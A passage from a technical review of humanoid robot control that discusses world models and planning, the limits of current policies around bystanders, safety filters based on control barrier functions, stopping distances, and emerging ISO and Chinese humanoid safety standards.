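All five systems learned to use objects, by stepping on them, vaulting over them, sitting on them or passing beneath them. Responding to a person who walks into the robot's path is a different problem. Zhuang and colleagues and Allshire and colleagues train with stationary scenery. Wu and colleagues moved boxes, but these were obstacles the robot had already learned to cross. During training, they also placed other boxes near the path to teach the policy to ignore irrelevant objects. The reward function they published penalises contact between parts of the robot's own body but has no separate term for hitting other things, so a collision lowers the reward only if it disturbs the motion. A policy trained this way could ignore a bystander next to the path, as it would an irrelevant box.

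The height map in *PGMT* records the shapes of things but not what they are. The paper lists this as a limitation because the policy can't easily tell an obstacle from an object it is meant to use. A standing person, for example, would appear as a tall, narrow block.

HALO recognises people as destinations. Its skills include walking to a person and following one, and in simulation the robot succeeds if it stops within a metre of its target. It is also slow to change its plan. The first half-second of each new plan repeats the old one to keep the movement smooth, and up to a third of a second can pass before the next plan begins. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, the robot covers between 50 and 83 centimetres before a new plan can alter its course. The tracker receives new depth images much sooner, but its main task is to follow the plan, though its reward includes a small penalty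 for contact with parts of the robot's body other than the hands and feet. Neither the planner nor the tracker predicts where a person will be next, which would require something like planning with a learned model.

HALO's training data probably also contain few detours. For most skills, the program generates the motion first and then searches the room for a place where it fits, keeping the pelvis at least 35 centimetres from any obstacle. The examples therefore seldom show the robot changing its route to avoid something like a chair.

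Soft surfaces have received some attention. Hu and colleagues found that a policy trained on rigid floors shuffled its feet or caught its toes on thick carpet, where the feet sink 1 to 2 centimetres. They corrected this by varying the floor's stiffness in training. The robots in *PGMT* and in Allshire and colleagues' work walked through vegetation. However, Allshire and colleagues represent each scene as a single rigid surface and say that deformable objects would need better simulators. A robot that has climbed only rigid boxes has never felt a cushion give way under its hand or had to distinguish a coat on a stand from a person wearing one.

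None of the five papers reports success rates with glass. A laser beam can pass through a clean pane, and a stereo camera may measure the distance to objects behind it. Hu and colleagues set pixels without a valid distance to the far limit of 2.5 metres so that they don't look like nearby obstacles. This is sensible for ordinary noise, but a glass door that returned no distance would look like open space. Their rendered training images were also least accurate for glass, mirrors and screens. Zhuang and colleagues fill in missing distances from the surrounding pixels, which could also hide a pane.

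Height maps also can't show the space under a tabletop, because they store only one height for each point on the floor. A tabletop and a solid block of the same height look identical in the map. Allshire and colleagues name overhanging obstacles as a limitation. A depth image can show the gap under a table, and HALO needs that information for crouching and crawling.

An obstacle may also fit none of the motions the robot has learned. In the system of Wu and colleagues, approach speed and obstacle height together determine which skill the robot uses. At 1 metre per second, the training heights were 36, 58, 76 and 94 centimetres, each varied by up to 5 centimetres. A box 67 centimetres high falls between the ranges of two climbing skills, and the published tests don't include such a box. The policy might blend the neighbouring skills successfully, or it might mistime both. A person steering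 the robot can stop it, but the policy hasn't been trained to refuse a command to go forward.

The robots of Zhuang and colleagues and *PGMT* must be given a suitable reference motion, and allowing larger leg errors cannot turn a walk into a vault. HALO comes closest to having an alternative. Its top-level model can hold the current pose, insert another step or ask the operator a question, and it is instructed to ask when the scene is ambiguous. However, it makes these decisions only about every one and a half seconds while the planning model is running, so it can refuse an unsuitable task but cannot stop a kick that has already begun.

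## World models: predicting what a movement will do

A policy that turns depth images directly into actions does not calculate what each action will lead to. It chooses actions that tended to earn reward in similar situations during training. A world model makes the consequences explicit. It is a learned function that takes the present state s and an action a and predicts the next state:

ŝ(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

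A program can forecast the result of a whole sequence of actions by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. A physics simulator does this with equations and object shapes that engineers supply. A world model learns from recordings instead, so it could predict the behavior of things that are hard to simulate, such as a soft cushion. For a robot with a camera, an encoder network usually compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image.

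Engineers can use such a model in place of a simulator, training a policy on the outcomes it predicts. They can also run it on the robot to compare possible actions before choosing one, which is called planning. A third use is to train a network to make predictions and then reuse its internal features, since features that help predict a scene may also help choose actions.

Researchers have trained a blind four-legged robot on imagined experience, which a world model generates. In *World Model-based Perception for Visual Legged Locomotion*, Lai, Cao and colleagues (2024) decided against this for a four-legged robot with a depth camera. Their world model learned from a simulator, so its imagined data could not be more accurate than the simulator's data, which was already easy to produce. Imagined experience makes more sense when the model has learned from a real robot. Recent work on humanoids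 has concentrated on planning and on better features.

### Scoring three arm movements

Suppose that a robot has to move its hand 30 centimetres to a cup, and that a jug stands close to the straight path. For each candidate movement, the world model predicts where the arm will go. The program then calculates the progress towards the cup and the clearance, which is the smallest distance between the arm and the jug. The designers want a clearance of 10 centimetres and deduct 3 points for each centimetre short of that:

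score = progress − 3 × max(0, 10 − clearance)

| Movement | Predicted progress | Predicted clearance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach | 30 cm | 2 cm | 6 |
| Raised arc | 22 cm | 12 cm | 22 |
| Keep still | 0 cm | 15 cm | 0 |

The robot chooses the arc. In model predictive control, it carries out only the first part of the movement, then takes a new image and plans again, so it can respond if someone has moved the jug.

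The choice also depends on the size of the penalty. At half a point per centimetre, the straight reach would score 26 and be chosen, even though it passes 2 centimetres from the jug. With this kind of score, enough progress can outweigh a near miss, whereas a safety filter would block any movement that came too close.

Real planners compare many more candidates. A common procedure, the cross-entropy method, tries a batch of random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws a new batch similar to those, and repeats.

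### Planning on real robots

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ego-Vision World Model for Humanoid Contact Planning*, used planning to make a G1 brace its hands against a wall when pushed, block a flying ball and duck under a low arch. They first trained a blind controller to follow commands for hand position, body height and walking speed. Instead of using demonstrations of the tasks, they gave the controller random hand and height commands near a ball, a wall or an arch in simulation and recorded the results, including failures such as falls.

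From a small depth image and the body readings, the trained model predicts the next latent state and the probability of a failure. It also predicts a value Q, an estimate of the total reward that will follow an action. Twenty-five times a second, the planner compares 1,024 sequences of four actions by their average value:

score = (Q₀ + Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃) / 4

If the predicted probability of failure passes 0.9, all later values in that sequence count as zero. If each step lasts one planning cycle, four steps cover only 0.16 seconds, so the values have to account for everything after that.

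The table shows the average reward in simulation for different planning lengths.

| Actions planned ahead | Wall | Ball | Arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0557 | −0.0066 | −0.0396 |
| 2 | 0.0607 | 0.0056 | 0.0154 |
| 4 | 0.0614 | 0.0061 | 0.0157 |
| 6 | 0.0617 | 0.0053 | 0.0115 |

When planning only one action ahead, the robot tended to stay in its default position and ignore the coming contact. Planning two actions ahead produced nearly all of the improvement. Planning six had no clear further benefit, and the results on the arch varied much more from run to run.

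Some of the improvement may come from averaging the four values rather than from looking ahead. If the errors in the four values are independent and each has variance σ², the error in their average has variance σ²/4. Liu and colleagues chose this score partly because averaging makes the value estimates less noisy.

The real robot performed all three tasks and blocked a box, which was not in its training. It raised its hands to the wall only when someone pushed it, so it wasn't replaying a fixed movement. However, the paper gives no success rates for the real robot, and a person controlled its walking.

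*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner that learned from real video. Its encoder was pretrained on a large video collection, and its world model then learned from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The user supplies a picture of the finished task, and the planner looks for the movement whose predicted result is closest to that picture:

cost(a) = ‖f(s, a) − s_goal‖

Here s_goal is the latent state of the picture. The researchers tested the model on arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, and ran each task ten times in each laboratory. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. A behavioural cloning policy trained on the same collection of robot recordings succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box.

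The planner achieved these results with human help. For each task, a person also supplied pictures of two intermediate stages, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The computer needed 16 seconds to choose each movement, so a person could reach in and withdraw between two images without appearing in either. The planner also scores a movement only by how closely its predicted result resembles the goal picture, so it penalises knocking against something on the way only if the collision makes that result look less like the goal.

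### Steering BeyondMimic away from obstacles

The tracking policies described earlier are only the first stage of BeyondMimic. For the second stage, Liao and colleagues ran policies trained on walking motions in a simulator, recorded their states and actions, and trained a diffusion model on the recordings. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into something resembling its training data by removing a little noise at a time. Here, the result is a short plan that contains both actions and body states:

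τ = [a(t), s(t+1), a(t+1), …, s(t+16), a(t+16)]

This method generates actions and the resulting states together, whereas a world model in the strict sense predicts the result of a given action. But the states are still a forecast, and engineers can use them to steer the robot. A rule such as "keep away from the table" concerns where the body will be, so it is easier to apply to these states than to a list of joint targets.

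The program steers the plan at each of the 20 denoising steps. It calculates how a cost G would change if the plan changed slightly, and moves the plan towards a lower cost:

τ ← denoised τ − η ∇G(τ)

where η sets the strength of the steering. Because the model has learned which actions go with which states, changing the predicted states also changes the actions.

For obstacles, G adds up a term B(x) for every body part at every predicted step, where x is the gap between that part and the nearest obstacle:

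B(x) = −ln x, if x ≥ δ

B(x) = −ln δ + ½[((x − 2δ)/δ)² − 1], if x < δ

If, for example, δ is 0.05 metres, B is 0.69 at a gap of 50 centimetres and 2.30 at 10 centimetres. Its slope in this range is 1/x, so the steering is five times as strong at 10 centimetres as at 50. At contact, B is high but finite, at about 4.5, so another goal, such as reaching a target, could still outweigh it.

A motion-capture system in the laboratory, rather than the robot's own sensors, located the obstacles. It also improved the estimate of the robot's position, and a separate computer ran the diffusion model. The demonstration therefore shows that the robot can steer around obstacles when an external system supplies their positions.

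Liao and colleagues don't report how often it avoided them. Their published success rates are for walking while being pushed (100 per cent of 50 runs) and following joystick commands (80 per cent). A version that described the body by joint angles instead of positions failed every joystick run. They suspect that this version's basic control was too fragile, and that steering pushed it even further outside the training distribution.

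Obstacles appear only in the cost function, which uses the same obstacle map for every predicted step, so it doesn't predict that a person will step sideways. If each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as is usual for such policies, the plan looks about a third of a second ahead, or 32 centimetres at a walking speed of 1 metre per second. The model also learned only from walking motions, and Liao and colleagues found that diffusion models of this kind can get stuck in one skill when the skill they need is too different from it.

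They also noticed that when the robot fell or its supporting frame blocked it, the diffusion policy kept it mostly still, while policies trained by reinforcement learning often make a robot move erratically. They did not measure this difference. If it holds more generally, a robot whose arm is blocked by a table might do less damage under the diffusion policy than under a tracking policy.

### When the forecast is wrong

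A model trained only on collision-free motion cannot reliably predict collisions. Suppose every recording shows an arm moving through empty space. The rule "next position = position + movement" fits this data perfectly, but at a table it predicts that the hand will pass through the wood. A model that stopped the hand at the surface would fit equally well, so nothing in the data favors it. The model needs recordings of contact to learn how hard the hand will hit or whether the robot will fall.

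BeyondMimic's planner partly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to predict what a collision does. It needs only the body's future position and the obstacle's shape, which comes from a separate source. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) uses similar geometric knowledge. A humanoid learned a three-dimensional model of its own body and used it to plan an arm movement through a round hole in a board. The model contains no physics, however, so the robot needed external support when it copied a person's whole-body movements.

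Planning can make prediction errors more harmful than their average size suggests. The planner selects the action with the best predicted score, and that score may be high only because the model is wrong. In the jug example, if the model overestimated the clearance of the straight reach by 8 centimetres, that movement would score 30 and the planner would choose it over the arc.

The more candidates the planner compares, the more likely it is to find such an error. Suppose that every movement really has a clearance of 5 centimetres, and that the model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. On average, the best predicted clearance will be about 7.5 centimetres among three candidates and nearly 15 among 1,024. Similar movements usually have similar errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but a search that reaches unfamiliar movements can find much larger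 errors.

Researchers therefore restrict the search. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in training. Liu and colleagues warn that value estimates are unreliable for actions outside the recordings, and they plan only a few steps before taking a new image. These precautions also limit the robot in an emergency, since they may exclude a sudden leap aside.

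Errors also compound when predictions become inputs for further predictions. If the error grows by 10 per cent at each step, then after 30 steps it has been multiplied by

1.1³⁰ ≈ 17

At 50 steps a second, an error of 1 centimetre would grow to 17 centimetres in 0.6 seconds. *V-JEPA 2* lists this accumulation of error as a limit on long plans. The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are 10 billion sequences of ten actions.

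A model that forecasts several future moments at once does not have to feed its predictions back in as inputs. *ζ0* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a G1 robot, forecasting features of the camera image and the angles of 29 joints over the next 0.6 seconds. In simulation, the joint error was 3.7 degrees at 0.2 seconds, 4.3 at 0.4 and 4.5 at 0.6. It grew by a factor of 1.2 over the 20 steps from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, compared with the factor of 6.7 that would result from growth of 10 per cent a step. Assuming that the robot would hold its current pose gave an error of 9.4 degrees at 0.6 seconds.

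These forecasts come from one run of each of seven tasks that the model had been trained on, so they don't show how well it predicts unfamiliar situations. An error of 4.5 degrees at the shoulder would shift the predicted position of the hand at the end of a half-metre arm by about 4 centimetres. The model doesn't forecast how the robot's body moves across the floor, so its joint forecast alone can't show how close it will come to a bystander.

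### What learning to predict adds

Lai and colleagues use a world model only to supply an input to the policy that controls a four-legged robot. The model learns to predict depth images and body readings, and the policy receives the model's internal state, which is updated every tenth of a second. In simulation, this policy scored 32.4 on average at crossing gaps, compared with 9.8 for a blind policy and 27.1 for a student trained to imitate a teacher. The real robot crossed an 85-centimetre gap and climbed a 55-centimetre step.

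Much of the benefit may come from memory. The camera points forwards, so the robot can't see the ground under its feet, but it saw that ground about a second earlier. Training the model on one-second stretches of recording was already enough for acceptable results. The student and the new policy also differ in how they were trained, because the student learned only by imitation and the new policy learned by reinforcement. Wu and colleagues' climbing tests showed that this difference alone can have a large effect. A fairer test would compare the new policy with one that has the same memory and reinforcement learning but no training in prediction.

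The system in *ζ0* goes further and uses its forecast as an extra input when it generates the next actions. It is a world action model, meaning a policy that learns to predict future observations as well as to act. It makes one forecast from the current situation and doesn't compare alternative actions. The researchers added it to two vision-language-action models, Ψ0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The table gives success rates in per cent.

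| Policy | Simulation, 420 trials | Real G1, 60 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Ψ0 | 44.8 | 61.7 |
| Ψ0 with forecast | 63.6 | 78.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 70.5 | 75.0 |
| GR00T N1.7 with forecast | 79.5 | 85.0 |

When the researchers withheld the forecast from the policy during both training and testing, the scores in simulation fell to 47.1 and 73.3 per cent, close to those of the original models. This is good evidence that these policies use the forecast, although each version had only one training run. The evidence from the real robot is weaker. GR00T succeeded 51 times with the forecast and 45 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Only one of the six real tasks, carrying a roll of tape around an obstacle, was designed to test avoidance. The published totals imply that Ψ0 succeeded at that task in 5 of 10 trials with the forecast and 4 of 10 without it.

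The forecast also adds no new information, since the model calculates it from the same images, body readings and instruction that the policy already receives. It can only put that information into a more useful form. A policy might be able to learn that form during training and then work without the forecast.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They argue that comparisons between vision-language-action models and world action models often mix up three differences: the pretrained network, the way training uses future observations, and whether the finished policy still makes predictions. They kept the policy's network fixed and changed only the training. In their method, which they call a Just Action Model, a small extra network uses the features of the current image to predict the features of a later one:

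loss = action loss + λ × [1 − cos(predicted features, recorded features)]

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction, and λ sets the weight of the prediction. After training, the researchers discard the extra network, and the policy chooses actions without making a prediction.

They applied this to two world action models, FastWAM and ImageWAM. Both learn by generating future video or images but already skip that step when the robot is running. The table shows success rates (%) on 1,506 altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus.

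| Training | FastWAM's network | ImageWAM's network |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 45.6 | 61.4 |
| Actions and generating future images | 55.3 | 65.3 |
| Actions and features of the current image | 44.6 | 69.7 |
| Actions and features of later images | 55.6 | 80.0 |

Learning to predict the future improved both networks without requiring them to generate images. With a simpler set of target features, FastWAM's network reached 64.5 per cent. For ImageWAM's network, learning to describe the current image accounted for 8 of the 19 points gained, so part of the improvement came from learning to represent the scene rather than to predict it. The method also raised the score of a policy built on a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, from 77.0 to 81.1 per cent.

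The effect on tasks that may require a new movement was mixed. Yu and colleagues compared their method, using the best target features for each network, with training on image generation. For FastWAM's network, their method raised success from 67.3 to 81.4 per cent when the layout changed and from 50.3 to 68.0 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. For ImageWAM's network, success rose from 65.0 to 72.3 per cent when the layout changed but fell from 54.8 to 49.2 per cent when the starting pose changed. This network improved most with changed camera positions and image noise, where the correct movement stays the same.

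These results are compatible with those from *ζ0*. Chen and colleagues keep the pretrained vision-language network frozen, so learning to predict can't improve its features, and the policy can benefit only by using the forecast. In the Just Action Model, the prediction loss changes the visual network itself, so the benefit remains after the extra network is removed.

Two humanoid systems, both called *WholeBodyWAM* (2026), also differ on this point. The first uses future image features only in training, although it still predicts body motion alongside its actions. It takes a new image after every 32 actions, or about every 1.1 seconds. The second predicts future images and whole-body commands together. Its researchers point out that most work on world action models concerns arms or tabletop tasks, which is also true of the comparison by Yu and colleagues.

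### When a forecast is worth making

A reactive policy, which goes straight from observations to actions, can get a robot across obstacles without explicit prediction, as Wu and colleagues' climbing robot showed. Such a policy can still prepare for what comes next, because reinforcement learning counts later rewards. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward after action a, the best action is

a* = argmax over a of Q(s, a)

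and the formula contains no predicted state. When Liu and colleagues chose actions in this way, by planning only one action ahead, the robot did badly with the ball and the arch. But their values came from recordings of random actions, so this says little about reactive policies in general. An ordinary policy trained by reinforcement learning soon matched their planner at blocking the ball, though it did much worse at the arch.

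Predicting while the robot is operating has a clearer advantage when the goal or the penalties change after training. With BeyondMimic's diffusion model, an engineer can add a penalty for approaching a new obstacle without any retraining. A reactive policy trained without such a penalty in its reward would need new training. An explicit forecast also lets a separate safety filter check a planned movement before the robot carries it out.

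When people are nearby, both advantages depend on predicting their movements as well as the robot's. A child walking at 1 metre per second covers 40 centimetres during a kick that lasts 0.4 seconds, so a planner that assumes the child will stand still may approve a kick that hits them. The tests in *ζ0* include drying a person's hair, but every policy succeeded in at least 8 of 10 trials, with or without a forecast. Neither that test nor the obstacle demonstrations by Liu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues measured how accurately a model predicts a bystander's next step.

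## Keeping people safe and testing for it

A policy that completes a task in an unfamiliar room can find the object it needs and adapt its movement to it, but it may not avoid people. A robot can knock a child over on its way to a chair and still sit down correctly. Avoiding people also requires a lower failure rate than completing the task. Hu and colleagues' humanoid completed 91 per cent of its trials in new places, which is a good result for sitting and crouching, but a robot that hit someone in 9 per cent of trials would be unacceptable.

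Engineers can reduce the danger with safeguards that work even when the policy is wrong. They can keep people at a distance, limit the robot's speed and force, filter its actions, and give someone a way to stop it. Each safeguard is harder to apply to a robot that has to balance.

### How much room a robot needs

A barrier around a stage protects the audience whatever the policy does, provided that it stands far enough away. The distance depends partly on how far a limb travels before it can stop. If a hand moves at speed v, the robot takes a time t to react, and the arm then brakes at a rate a,

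stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

A hand moving at 3 metres per second travels 0.30 metres during a 0.1-second delay before braking starts. It travels another 0.15 metres while braking at 30 metres per second squared, for a total of 0.45 metres. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds.

| Speed | During the delay | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 0.12 m |
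| 3 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.15 m | 0.45 m |
| 5 m/s | 0.50 m | 0.42 m | 0.92 m |

The delay includes taking an image, detecting the person in it and changing the motors' commands. At 3 metres per second, halving the delay shortens the stopping distance to 0.30 metres, while doubling the braking shortens it only to 0.38 metres. The person may also be moving. The hand needs 0.2 seconds to stop, and a child running towards it at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in that time, so they must start at least 0.85 metres apart.

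Suppose a robot in a martial arts show has a leg reach of 0.7 metres, may drift half a metre from its mark, and needs half a second to end a kick after a scanner detects someone crossing the barrier. The running child covers a metre in that time. Adding the three distances, the barrier should stand at least 2.2 metres from the mark, which also leaves room for a robot 1.3 metres tall to fall over. A barrier won't work if the robot's job is to hand people things, because they must be within its reach.

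### Limiting speed and force

The force of an impact rises with speed. If the moving limb acts like a mass m and the body part it hits like a spring of stiffness k, all the limb's kinetic energy goes into compressing the spring:

½mv² = ½kx²

The greatest force is kx, which gives

F = v√(mk)

A 3-kilogram foot moving at 5 metres per second hits with a force of 1,500 newtons if the stiffness is 30,000 newtons per metre (an illustrative value). At 0.5 metres per second, the force is 150 newtons.

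A slow arm can still trap someone against a wall, so the robot needs a torque limit as well as a speed limit. If the elbow from the earlier example is capped at 20 newton-metres, the hand can press with at most 80 newtons, however far the policy moves the target angle. The legs are harder to limit, because a knee that needs 30 newton-metres to hold the body up will give way under the same cap.

Speed limits also interfere with the recorded motion. If the limiter slows the arm but not the recording, the arm falls behind and the policy commands it to catch up. Slowing the whole recording avoids this for gentle movements, but a jump or a spinning kick cannot work at a tenth of its normal speed.

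### The barrier condition

A safety filter checks each action that the policy chooses and changes it as little as possible if it would break a safety condition. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe situations and zero at the edge of safety. For a hand at distance d from a person, with a minimum distance d_min, a simple choice is

h = d − d_min

The filter accepts only actions for which

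dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how quickly the hand may use up its remaining margin. Since d shrinks at the speed with which the hand and the person approach each other, the condition becomes

closing speed ≤ α(d − d_min)

Suppose that α is 2 per second, d is 0.8 metres and d_min is 0.3 metres. The limit is then 2 × 0.5, or 1 metre per second. It falls to 0.2 metres per second at a distance of 0.4 metres and to zero at 0.3. If the hand is already at 0.2 metres, the limit is −0.2, so the hand has to retreat at 0.2 metres per second or faster. A hand that always moves exactly at the limit uses up its margin as

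h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

After one second, a margin of 50 centimetres has shrunk to about 7, but it never reaches zero.

If u is the hand's velocity, u_π is the velocity that the policy wants and n is the direction from the hand to the person, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² subject to n · u ≤ α(d − d_min)

If the policy commands the hand to move at 1.5 metres per second towards the person and 0.5 to the side, the filter reduces the speed towards the person to 1 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Progress towards a goal can outweigh the obstacle cost in BeyondMimic's planner, but it cannot outweigh this condition. The hand's velocity depends linearly on the joint speeds, so a whole-body filter can apply the same condition to every pair of a body part and a person. With 14 body parts and three people, the filter must satisfy 42 conditions at once.

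A filter that acts on torques has to intervene earlier, because a torque changes the speed only gradually. Engineers can handle this by applying the condition twice. They define ψ = dh/dt + αh and require that

dψ/dt ≥ −βψ

where β is a second rate. As long as ψ starts at zero or above, it stays there, and the original condition holds.

### When the condition is not enough

The value of α has to suit the robot's brakes. At the speed limit, the remaining margin is v/α, and the stopping distance must fit inside it:

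t + v / 2a ≤ 1/α

The hand in the earlier example meets this condition easily, since 0.1 + 3/60 is 0.15 seconds and 1/α is 0.5. But a walking robot might take 0.3 seconds to react and then brake at only 2 metres per second squared. With the same α, it could stop in time only from speeds up to 0.8 metres per second. Above that speed, a filter that ignored the robot's braking ability would allow approaches that end in a collision.

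People can also use up the margin by moving towards the robot. If a child walks towards it at 1 metre per second, the limit in the example requires the robot to stop approaching at 0.8 metres and to back away at 0.4 metres per second at 0.6 metres. If the child is running at 2 metres per second and is 0.4 metres away, the robot would have to retreat at 1.8 metres per second. If it can't move that fast, or there is a wall behind it, no available action meets the condition and the mathematical guarantee no longer applies.

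The filter also needs the true distance. If the sensors report 0.8 metres when the person is 0.6 metres away, the filter allows 1 metre per second instead of 0.6. Adding the largest expected measurement error to d_min solves this, but no margin protects a person the sensors miss altogether. A filter that relies on a learned forecast is also affected by errors in the forecast.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

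An emergency stop can cut power to a fixed factory arm and engage its brakes, but a humanoid that loses power falls over. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, calls this a new hazard that safety rules have to cover, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

A fall can do more damage than a kick. A 35-kilogram robot releases about 200 joules if it topples and its centre of mass drops by 60 centimetres, compared with 37.5 joules for a kick from the 3-kilogram foot at 5 metres per second. A stiff robot with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor takes only about 0.8 seconds to fall from a lean of 3 degrees to 30 degrees. If its joints go limp, it will probably collapse closer to its own feet, but still onto anyone who is holding it.

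The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot stays powered while it halts its arms, puts down any raised foot and crouches, and only then switches off. This takes time, so the keep-out distance needs a separate allowance for it. The controlled stop may also fail if the fault is in the balancing software or its sensors, and then the operator can only cut the power. In either case, the operator needs to reach the button quickly. The employee in Cupertino apparently had to look for the controls on her phone.

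Stopping a single limb can also make the robot fall, since it has only one foot on the ground during a kick. A 3-kilogram foot moving at 5 metres per second has a momentum of 15 newton-seconds, and a sudden stop transfers that momentum to the rest of the body. The strongest sideways or forward push in Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training was close to this, at 17.5 newton-seconds.

Even a slow correction shifts the robot's centre of mass. If a filter holds a 2.5-kilogram arm 40 centimetres away from where the dance requires it, the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram robot moves by almost 3 centimetres. A robot standing on one foot that is 7 centimetres wide starts to tip when its centre of mass moves more than 3.5 centimetres to either side of the middle of the foot.

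A tracking policy may also work against the filter, pushing harder when the filter holds an arm back, as it does when a table blocks the arm. If the filter wasn't running during training, the policy has not been trained to balance with it. Engineers can train the two together or add balance to the conditions the filter enforces. They can also apply the filter to the walking command and let the policy control the joints.

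### Experiments on humanoids

*SHIELD* (2025) filters the commanded walking velocity of a Unitree G1. A walking robot never follows its command exactly, so *SHIELD* uses a learned model of the robot's response to calculate the expected value of h, and applies the barrier condition to that value. The expected value can be positive even when there is a small chance of a violation. If the next value of h is 0.5 metres with a probability of 95 per cent and −0.1 metres otherwise, the expected value is 0.47 metres.

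The researchers first tested the robot with fixed obstacles, then took it outdoors among people. In some of the outdoor tests, a person with a joystick steered the robot directly at people, and the filter had to prevent a collision. In others, the robot received no command and had to stay where it was until someone came too close. These tests include a person moving towards the robot, which most studies of agile humanoids leave out. However, they cover only where the robot walks. The filter acts on the walking command, which does not include kicks, so it cannot stop one.

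*Chasing Autonomy* (2026) uses the barrier condition at much higher speeds. Its G1 ran at up to 3.3 metres per second on a treadmill and covered more than 250 metres without a break on outdoor pavements. To avoid obstacles, the robot updates a local map from its laser scanner, and a planning layer applies the condition at every step of its plan. The researchers demonstrated this outdoors with real obstacles. With the braking assumed above for a walking robot, a G1 at 3.3 metres per second would need 3.7 metres to stop. Both feet also leave the ground during each stride, and the robot can't brake or turn while it is in the air.

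The available measurements for limbs are of a robot's contact with itself. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a safety filter on a simulated humanoid that had to follow hand movements and sidesteps that would make its body parts collide. Without the filter, the left hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso, and the feet overlapped by more than 3 centimetres. With the filter, the body parts stayed apart throughout, even though the filter's model of the robot deliberately differed from the simulated one. This is good evidence that a filter can correct arms and legs while the robot keeps moving. Avoiding a person is harder because the robot has to estimate the person's position with a camera, whereas it knows the position of its own torso from its joint sensors.

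*DODGER* (2026) uses a barrier function only in training, to teach a navigation policy to avoid moving obstacles. The finished policy runs without a filter, and it guided a real humanoid among several moving obstacles. This avoids the conflict between filter and policy, but nothing else corrects the policy if it misjudges an unfamiliar situation. Engineers could still add a filter, which should have to intervene less often than it would for a policy trained without the barrier function.

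### Safety standards in late 2026

No published international standard yet specifically covers the safety of balancing robots. The closest is ISO 25785-1, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed in June 2026 as a committee draft open for consultation. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft sets safety requirements for all significant hazards of these robots, in intended use and in misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. ISO's public summary gives no limits for speed, force or distance, and the requirements can still change. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses. DIN's *Robotics*, the German standards body's project page, lists a European version begun in January 2026.

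ISO 25785-1 will not cover robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under an operator's control. It will also apply only in industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a restaurant dance or a children's show. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the revised standard 10218-1 for industrial robots, would not cover them either, because it excludes service robots in places open to the public.

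Robots that serve the public come under ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for service robots. In June 2026, a new edition was in ISO's final approval phase. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions of physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, which concerns how reliably the protective systems work. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide to five ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots, including the new edition of ISO 13482. In September, none of the five had been published. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation still applies from 20 January 2027, so manufacturers will have to demonstrate safety before a standard fully describes how to do so for a walking humanoid.

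China has moved faster. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The first six standards followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements and the sixth covers platforms for testing robots in simulation, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). The six standards are voluntary, according to the trade site RFID World.

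Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives a recommended top speed near people of 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. A robot should also grasp rigid objects with one arm in at least 90 per cent of attempts, and calculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. The speed recommendation applies to walking, so a robot that kicks at 5 metres per second while standing still would comply. The grasping figure measures completed tasks and doesn't show whether dropped objects hit anyone.

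Binding rules are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) opened a one-week comment period on plans for nine mandatory standards. Xinhua reports that one will cover mechanical safety. Another will cover ethical design, including a rule that the user must actively confirm intimate physical contact. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports an 18-month drafting period, so the standards would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest.

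*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

### A test with people in the way

A useful safety test has to create the situations that a task test leaves out. Testers first freeze the software version, then choose rooms, furniture and obstacles that the developers have not seen or used in training. Developers who know the test scenes can adjust the robot to them.

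Next, the testers work out the space the robot's limbs pass through during each motion and place a soft dummy with force sensors inside it. They vary how far the dummy intrudes, from a few centimetres at the edge to the middle of a kick's path. In some trials the dummy stands just outside the space, to check whether the robot stops unnecessarily. The robot should stop when the dummy is inside the space, whereas in the distractor test of the parkour policy, the right response was to ignore the new object.

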